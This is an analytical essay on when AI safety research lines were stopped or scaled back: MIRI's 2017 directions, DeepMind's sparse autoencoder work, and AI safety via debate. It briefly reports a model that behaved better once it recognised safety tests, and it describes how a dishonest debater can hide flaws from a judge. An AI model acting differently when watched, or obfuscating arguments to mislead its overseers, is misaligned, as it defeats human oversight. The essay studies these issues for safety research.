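The uncertainty about what went wrong matters because the right response depends on the cause. A better attempt might work if the problem was poor execution, but it would waste more time if the theory was wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three explanations are equally likely, and that a better attempt has a 6% chance of success if execution was to blame and none otherwise. Its overall chance is then 2%, so the team should look for a new plan if doing so has a 3% chance.

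But if the team could first find out what had gone wrong, it would choose the rescue if execution was to blame, which is one case in three, and the search otherwise. Its chance of success would rise to 4%, from 3% with the search alone, so a diagnosis would be worth up to one percentage point. Stopping without a diagnosis makes sense only if getting one would be slow, expensive or unreliable. MIRI made some progress towards a diagnosis, because the staff who tried to rescue the work had to look for what was wrong with it.

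With the same numbers, a group whose best alternative had only a 1% chance of success should attempt the rescue at once.

### What the freed effort was worth

Ending a line of research to do better work requires having better work to do. MIRI's leaders said their disappointment with the 2017 research had left them no less pessimistic about other people's proposals, and that their next project probably wouldn't resemble anything popular elsewhere. They named no replacement, but they might host a variety of approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry some of the old theory forward.

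This is consistent, because a 3% chance is better than a 2% chance even though both are poor. But when the estimates are this small and uncertain, a slight change in either can reverse the decision. The case for stopping in 2020 depended on the search finding something.

Over the next two years, MIRI's leaders looked for new plans, gave the old research some support on a smaller scale, and debated with other researchers. The search doesn't seem to have turned up much, at least on the technical side. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't see a way out through hard work alone. A staff member later said that MIRI had no plan for solving alignment. He said that several ideas offered a little hope and deserved funding, and that the 2017 directions might still be among them.

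MIRI had assets of about $20 million at the end of 2022, so paying a few people to continue would not have forced it to drop anything else. The scarce resource was the attention of Soares, Yudkowsky and a handful of others, so the opportunity-cost argument is fairly strong for them. It is much weaker for a small team that still believed in the theory.

Some of the benefit of stopping may have gone to other organisations. Buck Shlegeris and Seraphina Nix were at MIRI in 2020 and later worked at Redwood Research, Nix on the injury classifier and Shlegeris on AI control. MIRI didn't say which of its staff left because of the change, so it would be wrong to credit the decision with Nix's and Shlegeris's later work. But if people do leave a stopped line for other safety research, their later work is part of the benefit of stopping.

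### The cost of closing unpublished research

From 2018, MIRI kept most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction its reporters had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

Soares had several reasons for keeping MIRI's research private. His researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to consider the consequences of publishing an idea they were still working out. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time. His main worry was that an insight into controlling AI might help people build more powerful AI. If MIRI's discoveries were like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors but makes nothing faster, he thought MIRI should publish them as widely as possible. But they might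 instead be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares thought it very hard to know in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make.

He also listed the drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less scientific feedback from outside, and would give donors less to judge it by. He expected MIRI to feel the full effect of most of these. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that donors did complain that they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other places to give. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, nevertheless gave $4.38 million in 2020.

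Soares's list didn't mention the drawbacks of secrecy if the work failed. Redwood described its classifier's mistakes in enough detail for its critics and its adviser to argue about whether the attempt had been a fair test. Nobody outside MIRI could do that for the 2017 directions, because the December 2020 announcement gave no technical account of what had gone wrong. Outsiders had to take the verdict on trust, and the hypothetical group with a 1% alternative would have had nothing to resume. Secrecy also made the failure harder to diagnose, since people who had not built the system and had no stake in the theory might have been better than Soares at judging whether the idea or the attempt was at fault.

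The loss may have been small. Soares had found that few outsiders cared about the problems MIRI was working on, and that those who read its papers often misunderstood why it had written them, so perhaps nobody would have taken the project up. Publishing could also still have been dangerous after the project failed, since a half-working alternative to gradient descent could give somebody else ideas. But MIRI didn't have to publish a design. Even a page on which obstacles the team kept meeting, and whether they looked like faults in the theory, would have helped anyone thinking of trying something similar. Soares had warned in 2018 that holding results back could lead others to duplicate the effort, and that applies to dead ends as well.

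### The move to policy and communication

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work, an alternative it had lacked in 2020. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some of them more than they expected. The public and politicians had also proved more willing to listen to warnings about extinction. The leaders still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than anything else they knew of.

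That is a better opportunity-cost argument than the one in 2020, because it includes the specific work that would replace the research. The new work is also meant to postpone the deadline, since a halt to AI development would give slow research the time it lacked.

One MIRI staff member disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term was in research. This person wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and expected persuading AI companies and scientists to achieve more in the next few years than new laws would. One reader feared that MIRI would fail to influence politics and would also put people off technical research.

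In June of the following year, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in the time available. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funding that used MIRI's legal and financial administration, but decided against both. A lack of money doesn't seem to have been the reason this time either, since MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

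By the end of 2025 MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and did a small amount of technical alignment research. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and roughly $8 million in 2026. The 2026 figure included $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance. Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had become a bestseller, and MIRI said some members of the US Congress had told it that the book influenced their thinking. It is hard to say how much any of this has made a halt more likely, and MIRI said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence.

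MIRI had wondered whether people who used to fund its alignment research would also pay for policy work. It later reported that its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal, including $1.6 million in matching funds. The new work is at least far more visible than the 2017 directions were. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), published in June, introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and listed six new papers on technical governance.

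### Researchers who kept working on related theory

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of MIRI's newsletter (2024) questioned the decision to let the agent foundations team go. The reader argued that the point of pausing AI is to use the extra time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't keep the theorists working so that they would have something ready if it expected theory to matter during a pause.

A MIRI staff member replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and was open to work that would be valuable only if a pause happened. He thought it was good that agent foundations work existed, but said MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in that area in particular to keep supporting it. The newsletter had mentioned only the lack of time. A successful campaign for a halt would be a reason to bring the team back if time were the whole problem, but more time might not be enough if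 the leaders also doubted the approach.

Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that this research might be critical and should be ready for a period when AI could help with it. He decided not to publish it after talking to the team, because he now thought the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could set the agenda and raise money themselves, than in one whose leaders had lost hope in their work. A new organisation called AFFINE then applied for grants for several of them but received relatively little, and they mostly had to look for funding individually.

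One of them was Abram Demski, who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that the decision process, and later the search for grants and jobs, had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had been out of work for over a month and was returning to his research without having secured any funding. Stopping a line of research has its own downsides, which in this case fell on the people most likely to continue it.

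Some sympathetic researchers accept MIRI's judgement of its own projects without giving up on theoretical research in general. One agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work MIRI used to fund probably wouldn't yield much, but remained optimistic about other mathematical approaches, such as singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how systems like neural networks learn.

A period when AI could help with theory also looks less speculative than it did in 2024. In 2026 MIRI published a memo about an internal OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry without human help. If AI can do original mathematics, theoretical work on alignment may go faster than Soares assumed, though the same progress probably brings the deadline nearer. Agent foundations is in a reasonable position to benefit, because much of it is public and some of the people who developed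 it are still working on it. The 2017 directions are not in that position unless MIRI releases its notes or the original researchers resume the work.

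## Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind: cut back after comparison with simpler methods

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind used numerical scores to measure its progress, whereas MIRI's researchers judged theirs largely by whether they felt less confused. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for making a model's internal activity readable, and the scores improved. In March 2025 the team reported that a much simpler tool had outperformed SAEs on a practical task. It cut back its SAE research but did not claim to have shown that SAEs don't work.

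### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number tends to respond to several unrelated things, so reading the numbers one at a time isn't much use. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents far more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern across the list. Only a few concepts apply to any one token.

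An SAE is a small neural network that tries to recover these patterns. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *z* of features, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation *x̂* of the original by adding up one pattern for each active feature, in proportion to the feature's strength. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between the two. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They label the features afterwards, usually by asking a language model what the texts that activate a feature have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as early examples. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden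 Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and strengthening it made the model mention the bridge in every answer.

Two teams introduced sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023, and the method quickly became popular. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga attributes much of this popularity to the charisma of Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and to the number of young researchers he was mentoring.

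A linear probe, by contrast, starts from a concept that researchers have already chosen. They collect examples with and without the concept, then fit a weight to each number in the activations so that the weighted sum is high when the concept is present. Training a probe takes little time or compute, but it requires labelled examples, and the probe detects only what researchers thought to look for.

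### Why better scores told the team little

Researchers usually grade an SAE by how accurately it rebuilds the activations with a given number of active features. The team admits in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its December 2025 account of the work, that it made significant tactical errors in relying on this measure. It had hoped that SAEs would give a readable version of any activation, but after the first six months it didn't feel it had learned much about whether they would.

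The team couldn't say how low the reconstruction error had to go before an SAE became useful. A perfect reconstruction from readable features would have been wonderful, but the team thought it highly unrealistic. The scores could help the team choose between two SAE designs, but no score it was likely to see would have changed its decision about whether to work on SAEs at all.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) have since shown, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, that SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well even when some find far fewer of the true features than others. They built artificial activations by combining about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200, so they knew which features an SAE should find. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four SAE designs they tried accounted for 71% of the variation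 in the activations. But one design recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

### The test on harmful intent

The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. It wanted a task that other people cared about, that had a clear score and that seemed to suit SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose detecting harmful requests in users' prompts, including requests that use a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals.

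The team expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better than linear probes with new kinds of prompt. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this.

The team ran the experiment on Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 similar prompts for validation and 3,850 unfamiliar prompts for testing. The unfamiliar prompts came from different collections, including one of harmless requests that sound toxic, and used different jailbreaks. The team also made harmless prompts that looked harmful by wrapping a dangerous request in an innocent instruction. In the training prompts, the instruction might be to count the words in the request; in the unfamiliar prompts, it might be to repeat the request in capitals.

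The score was the chance that a classifier would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Linear probes scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature were much worse and couldn't fit even the training prompts. Classifiers that used roughly 20 features could fit the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but, contrary to the team's prediction, they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

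The team had trained its SAEs on ordinary text, so it suspected that they had missed features specific to conversation. Fine-tuning them on chats closed only about half the gap. The remaining gap may have been small. Smith and colleagues call the 20-feature classifiers distinctly worse under unfamiliar conditions in their summary, but they report in their detailed results that five or more features largely close the gap to the linear probe.

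Some of the loss came from information that the SAEs discarded, which mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. When the team trained linear probes on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the score on familiar test prompts fell by about 0.002. On unfamiliar prompts, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones.

This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears. The linear probe was so close to perfect that an SAE could not have beaten it by a visible margin. The team also came to doubt its prediction. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to express it and could also have lost. The SAEs might also have learned the right concepts badly, missed some of them, or represented accidental patterns as neatly as real ones. The team guessed that several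 of these were true.

SAEs did help expose a flaw in the training data, a benefit that the scores don't measure. One of the features that best separated the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless collection contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions, so a classifier could have done well by relying on punctuation. The team removed differences like this before the final comparison, which presumably improved the linear probes too.

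### The wider comparison

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a similar comparison on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. For each task, they trained several classifiers and kept whichever did best on validation data, choosing first from five standard methods and then from the same five plus SAE classifiers. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on fresh data was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

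The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful when good training data was scarce. They cut the number of training examples to as few as two, reduced one of the two classes to as little as 5% of the data, and flipped up to half of the labels. For eight datasets, they also tested on altered text, such as a translation. On average, SAEs gave no meaningful improvement under any of these conditions.

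They also found that SAEs' apparent successes tended to disappear when the competing method was improved. SAE classifiers that used only a text's last token won on 2.2% of the datasets, and pooling features across the whole text raised this to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% against a stronger baseline that could also use the whole text.

### Acting on several weak results

Smith and colleagues found their own result disheartening, but it was not enough by itself to make them change direction. SAEs might suit other tasks better, and, as Steinhardt had warned, one failed attempt rules out very little of a broad idea. But other negative results had appeared at about the same time. One group found SAEs less effective than simpler methods at removing a model's knowledge of bioweapons. Another tried to make models bring a chosen concept into their answers, and found that asking for it in the prompt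 worked better than turning up an SAE feature. The clear successes were mostly in niche settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which are search patterns that programmers use. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple methods.

A few negative results can add up to strong evidence, even if each is weak on its own. Suppose someone gives SAEs a 50% chance of transforming interpretability, or odds of 1 to 1, and each negative result is twice as likely if SAEs won't transform it as if they will. One negative result lowers the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. Four independent ones lower them to 1 to 16, or about 6%.

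The four results are weaker evidence if they share a flaw. Suppose that, if SAEs are transformative in principle, there is still a 20% chance that everyone tested a poor set of them, so all four studies would fail. To keep each result as informative on its own as before, suppose also that a transformative method with good SAEs would fail any one test 37.5% of the time. The chance of four failures from a transformative method is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁴, or about 0.22, compared with 0.06 when the results were independent. The probability that SAEs are transformative falls to about 18% instead of 6%. More tests on the same SAEs could never lower it below about 17%, but a single test on a different set could move it much further.

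The real studies did overlap. Three of the four had an author from the DeepMind team. Both the team and Kantamneni et al. used Gemma Scope, DeepMind's own collection of SAEs, and took activations from layer 20 of a version of Gemma 2 9B. But Kantamneni et al. repeated their core results with Llama 3.1 8B and another group's SAEs. That makes a fault in Gemma Scope a less likely explanation, although a weakness common to all current SAEs would still affect both sets of SAEs.

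The team thought the field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense when they might transform everything else in interpretability. It didn't need to be certain that they wouldn't, because a big fall in that chance was a reason to spend less even if SAEs remained fairly useful. It reduced its work on improving SAEs, kept them as a tool, and turned to other subjects, including comparing versions of a model to see what training had changed and studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive.

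The team also said it might return to SAE research if it saw a particularly important and tractable direction or significant progress on the method's core faults. One such fault is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specialised feature covers them. For example, a feature for animals might stay inactive when the text mentions a rabbit because there is already a rabbit feature. A design called the Matryoshka SAE had recently made substantial progress on this problem, which the team called an optimistic sign. The conditions for returning are vague, since the team didn't say how much progress would be enough, but they are more than MIRI gave for its 2017 directions. The team also published enough about the experiment for others to run something similar.

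### When less effort is better than none

*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) describes a situation in which a researcher should keep reducing effort but never stop. The researcher faces an endless range of possible projects, with costs from low to extremely high. With probability *p*, exactly one project works, and each is equally likely to be the one. In each period the researcher chooses how many to try, and does best by starting with the cheapest.

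Each failure has two effects. It makes it less likely that anything will work, but it also rules out some of the places where the answer could have been. If the researcher has tried a share *s* of the projects without success, the chance that one of the others works is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

while the expected value of trying the next small batch is proportional to

p / (1 − ps)

As *s* grows, the chance that at least one untried project will work falls, but each untried project becomes more likely to work. If *p* = 0.5 and half the projects have been tried without success, the chance that any of the rest will work has fallen from 50% to 33%, yet each of them is a third more likely to work than it was at the start.

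This is why stopping is never the best choice in the model. Suppose the researcher planned to stop after one last period, and in that period worked up to the project whose expected benefit only just covered its cost. If everything in that period failed, the remaining projects would look slightly better than before, and the one with the lowest cost would now be worth trying. But costs keep rising, so the researcher does less and less work each period, approaching zero. The more usual model has a single project that is either good or bad. Every failure makes it look worse, and the researcher eventually gives up.

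SAE research is somewhere between the two. Many designs are untried, and the failure of one doesn't rule out the others. But the known failures might have a common cause, such as a concept like harmful intent not breaking down into a few features, in which case each failure is also evidence against the other designs. The model leaves this out. It also assumes that stopping completely has no extra benefit and that a small effort needs no upkeep. But somebody has to maintain the software and keep up with the literature, and one person working on SAEs for an afternoon a week may achieve nothing. Reducing effort is better than stopping when there are still varied ideas that take little work to test and a small effort can still produce results. DeepMind's decision to keep using SAEs where they helped, while doing much less to improve them, met those conditions fairly well.

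Benkert and Letina also warn managers against stopping research that seems to have gone on too long, because an outsider may not appreciate what the researcher has learned from the failures. They question setting an alarm clock for a project, a practice close to what the DeepMind team later recommended.

### Proxy tasks and the two-week limit

By December 2025 the team had given up its larger ambition of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now wanted every project to have a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal for future ones. The test on harmful intent was one such task. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the goal, a standard that reconstruction error had not met.

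Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have stopped misbehaving in safety tests, with a measured rate of 0%, but it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took a single pair of contrasting prompts, calculated the direction in the activations that separated them, and subtracted it while the model ran. The measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method. The DeepMind team says that a year earlier it would have expected SAEs to make such a job easier.

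The team recommends setting a time limit in advance for exploratory work, which starts from curiosity without a proxy task. It aims to see within two weeks whether a direction shows promise. When the time is up, the researchers should look for a task on which their findings make a difference, and move on if they can't find one. They may extend the limit once. The team accepts that some work, such as developing new model architectures, needs longer.

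Two weeks is much shorter than the one or two months Steinhardt thought would have been about right for Redwood's follow-up work. The team also describes a project at Anthropic that would have struggled under its two-week rule. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction associated with the model's usual assistant persona, which later led to ideas for practical tests. The team thinks such freedom suits people with unusually good judgement and early access to new models, but not most researchers.

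The limit is easier to reconcile with Benkert and Letina's result if it applies to one approach at a time. The team says it is happy for someone to spend two weeks on one approach to a hard problem and then try another approach to it. The search can then be long even though each attempt is short, which seems reasonable as long as two weeks is enough to tell a bad approach from a slow one.

### The case for full understanding

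Some researchers still want to understand models completely, and they object to more than the time limit. One commenter on the team's December post argued that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world, the commenter pointed out, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. (The DeepMind team does want results within about ten years, which explains part of the disagreement.)

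This argument is about rare, very large successes, so disappointing average results don't refute it. But famous scientists are a selected sample, because we don't remember the people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. It argues that the field already has plenty of such work, so one more researcher would usually do more good on a practical problem, though it admits that it's hard to tell how many people are really pursuing full reverse-engineering.

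The evidence from SAEs so far doesn't favour the ambitious view. According to the team, their reconstruction error shows no sign of going away. Larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones left in the error, which could mean that the method is still making progress or that the list of concepts is endless. The team suspects that models have a clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb. It is content to work with the clear structure, but anyone who wants a guarantee about a model's behaviour would need the rules of thumb as well.

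### Whether the test measured what SAEs are good for

In their February 2026 paper, Korznikov and colleagues ran the artificial-data experiment and also trained SAEs on real models while preventing part of each SAE from learning properly. In their strongest comparison, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for how well a language model could describe their features, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making precise edits to a model's answers.

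The restricted SAEs were only partly random, because each direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction and 0 a perpendicular one. A direction that has moved that far can have a similarity of 0.6 with something learned in training, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6. Concept detection scores fell much less, and in one comparison SAEs with fixed directions matched the normal ones at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the standard measures, not a verdict on SAEs. The results support the DeepMind team's view that those measures were poor guides, but they also mean that a low score on them would not have been a good reason to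 abandon SAEs.

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs more directly. They point out that in the main negative studies, researchers chose a concept in advance and then tried to detect it, remove it or add it to a model's answers. SAEs are at a disadvantage in these tasks because their features contain less information than the activations they are computed from. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are much better at finding concepts that nobody thought to specify. In one study, researchers trained an SAE on news headlines, picked the features that predicted how many readers engaged, and turned them into hypotheses to check. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas. Researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of the SAE to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. They found that a feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line,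 before the model had started the second line, which would end with that word.

An unreliable feature is less of a problem in this kind of work than in detecting harmful intent, where a detector that misses half the harmful prompts is useless. If a feature is active for only half of the headlines about protests, a researcher can still notice the pattern and then check it by labelling the headlines directly.

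The distinction fits the published results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them. Movva, a co-author, also led the headline study, so the positive evidence isn't fully independent either. The distinction also has exceptions. Finding an unexpected fault in a dataset, such as the question marks, is a search for an unknown concept, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results without an SAE, by looking at the texts that an ordinary linear probe scored highest. The DeepMind team also mentions a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, a known concept, although they did worse when all the text was in English.

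Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that many of the disagreements about SAEs come from differences in tasks and baselines. In one study that tried to control which language a model answers in, a simple direction scored 84.5 and an SAE scored 42.3, but the two methods acted on different layers of the model, so the gap may not be entirely due to the SAE. They also distinguish whether a feature is useful from whether it shows how the model works, because changing a feature can alter an answer through a mechanism the model wouldn't normally use.

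Work on SAEs has continued, including at DeepMind. The company announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its SAE collection, three weeks after the team explained its change of direction. Newer research, such as *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), cites Gemma Scope 2. Nanda also co-authored a December 2025 paper that uses SAEs to analyse large collections of text. He has told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he is now "a big convert to probes", but he also wants a portfolio of methods.

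The DeepMind team largely agrees with Peng and colleagues about what SAEs are good for. The team calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery and recommends building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study. The two groups still disagree about how much effort to put into discovery. A linear probe is the obvious choice for a company that wants to catch harmful requests, because the concept is already known, but someone worried that a model has a goal nobody has thought of would have nothing to train a probe on.

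The test on harmful intent was a fair test of the team's own prediction but a poor test of SAEs' usefulness for discovery, because the team had thousands of labelled examples and knew exactly what it was looking for. A better test of discovery would be an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and another group tries to find it. Researchers have already succeeded in such a game using SAEs, but they also had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents that a good text search might have found. Withholding those documents, and giving equal time to groups with and without SAEs, would show much more clearly whether SAEs deserve more effort than they now get at DeepMind. The team says it is still excited about this kind of SAE research.

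## AI safety via debate: a serious obstacle and a return to the problem

Sparse autoencoders may yet get more attention at DeepMind. Researchers did return to debate, a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, after a serious setback. In December 2020, two of its developers published an obstacle they couldn't overcome. Theorists have since solved part of the problem, and in 2026 a different team at Google DeepMind reported that training with debate worked better than training without it.

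### The 2018 proposal

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good, which stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In a debate, one AI system gives an answer, another argues against it, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws, so systems trained this way will learn to answer honestly.

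The debaters can narrow their dispute to one point, so the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The first debater wrote the code, and the second claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces through the function to show that it doesn't. The second disputes a single step, which uses a library (code written by somebody else). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation is for a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

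The 2018 paper showed that, in theory, this narrowing lets a judge with modest computing power referee a debate on any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes problems that would take astronomically long to solve directly. But the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Researchers didn't expect that of real AI systems, but hoped they would have shortcuts good enough to debate almost as well.

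### A flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe testing the method with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. The dishonest debaters found many ways to cheat, and the researchers blocked most of them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. To stop this, the researchers let the opponent question that debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement. With AI debaters, a saved copy of the debater could replace the teammate.

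The researchers had no fix for obfuscated arguments. To make such an argument, a dishonest debater starts with an answer to defend and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has made so many substantial false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

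Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Suppose F is false, and a debater arguing for F picks a statement A that neither side can settle. The debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims must be false, since a true A can't imply something false, and if A is false the first claim is wrong. Nobody knows which claim is false. The debater can split each claim in two again, using another statement that nobody can settle. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. An honest opponent who knows that F is false can say only that each claim has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

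If a judge distrusts every long argument whose opponent insists it contains a mistake, a dishonest opponent can defeat a true argument with 1,024 steps by making the same claim. Whether the argument is true or false, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says the risk of a flaw is low enough to ignore, and another who says it isn't. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because every step of the true argument is correct and so is nearly every step of the false one. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest physics arguments in which the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single small step to reach the right verdict. They thought this was probably unreasonable.

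The problem seems fairly general. The researchers could build similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. At each early split in an argument, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that the hope behind the 2018 proof had been too optimistic. When debaters have limited computing power, the conclusions a judge can trust are roughly those the debaters could have proved in full. Barnes and Christiano were pessimistic about checking arguments, except for those small enough to check by sampling steps at random and those robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. They believed many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind.

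### How far work on debate stopped

The post describes the problem as a possible "important quantitative limitation" and suggests two ways forward. One is to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. The other is to find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from patterns in its data, without requiring an argument for each answer. The researchers had been thinking about the second, and expected machine-learning experiments or theory to suit it better than experiments with people. The post does not announce that anyone is stopping. It seems to mark the end of the human debates and a change of emphasis, but not the abandonment of debate.

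Later events support that reading. In April 2021 Barnes, then at OpenAI, discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021) how imitative generalization, a technique of the second kind, could augment debate. When a reader of the post asked whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically and it would be exciting if someone did. A few weeks after the post, another researcher responded with an essay calling debate probably the most exciting direction in safety research.

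Other groups also continued to work on debate. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes work at Anthropic on an agenda developed with New York University. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to win debates about reading-comprehension questions and reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that this made judges more accurate, which earlier training had failed to do. At most, then, one team stopped running one kind of experiment, so it is an overstatement to cite debate as a line of research that ended and later resumed.

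### What the later theory changed

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In their version, an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For the computer program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) discusses extensions of the model and how they relate to the obstacle.

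This result avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up the narrowing that made debate attractive. Barnes and Christiano had already pointed out that if debaters are able to write out a whole proof, a checker can go over every step. The 2023 paper gave that fallback a rigorous basis, but it didn't restore the narrowing that the 2020 post had undermined.

Prover-estimator debate (2025) is designed to keep the narrowing. The first debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, assigns probabilities to these claims instead of having to say which one is false. The prover then picks one claim to examine further, and earns a reward only if it shows that the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent and correctly says whether they were too high or too low. This repeats at the next level down, with larger rewards at each level, until a claim is small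 enough for a person to judge.

Suppose, for example, a dishonest prover offers 20 claims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 5% chance of being false. The prover then has to pick one to challenge the estimator on. It will probably pick a true one, which shows only that the estimator was wrong by 5 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.25 points. The prover therefore gains very little by obfuscating. In the original version, the estimator would have lost the debate because it didn't know which claim was false, but here it loses almost nothing by admitting that.

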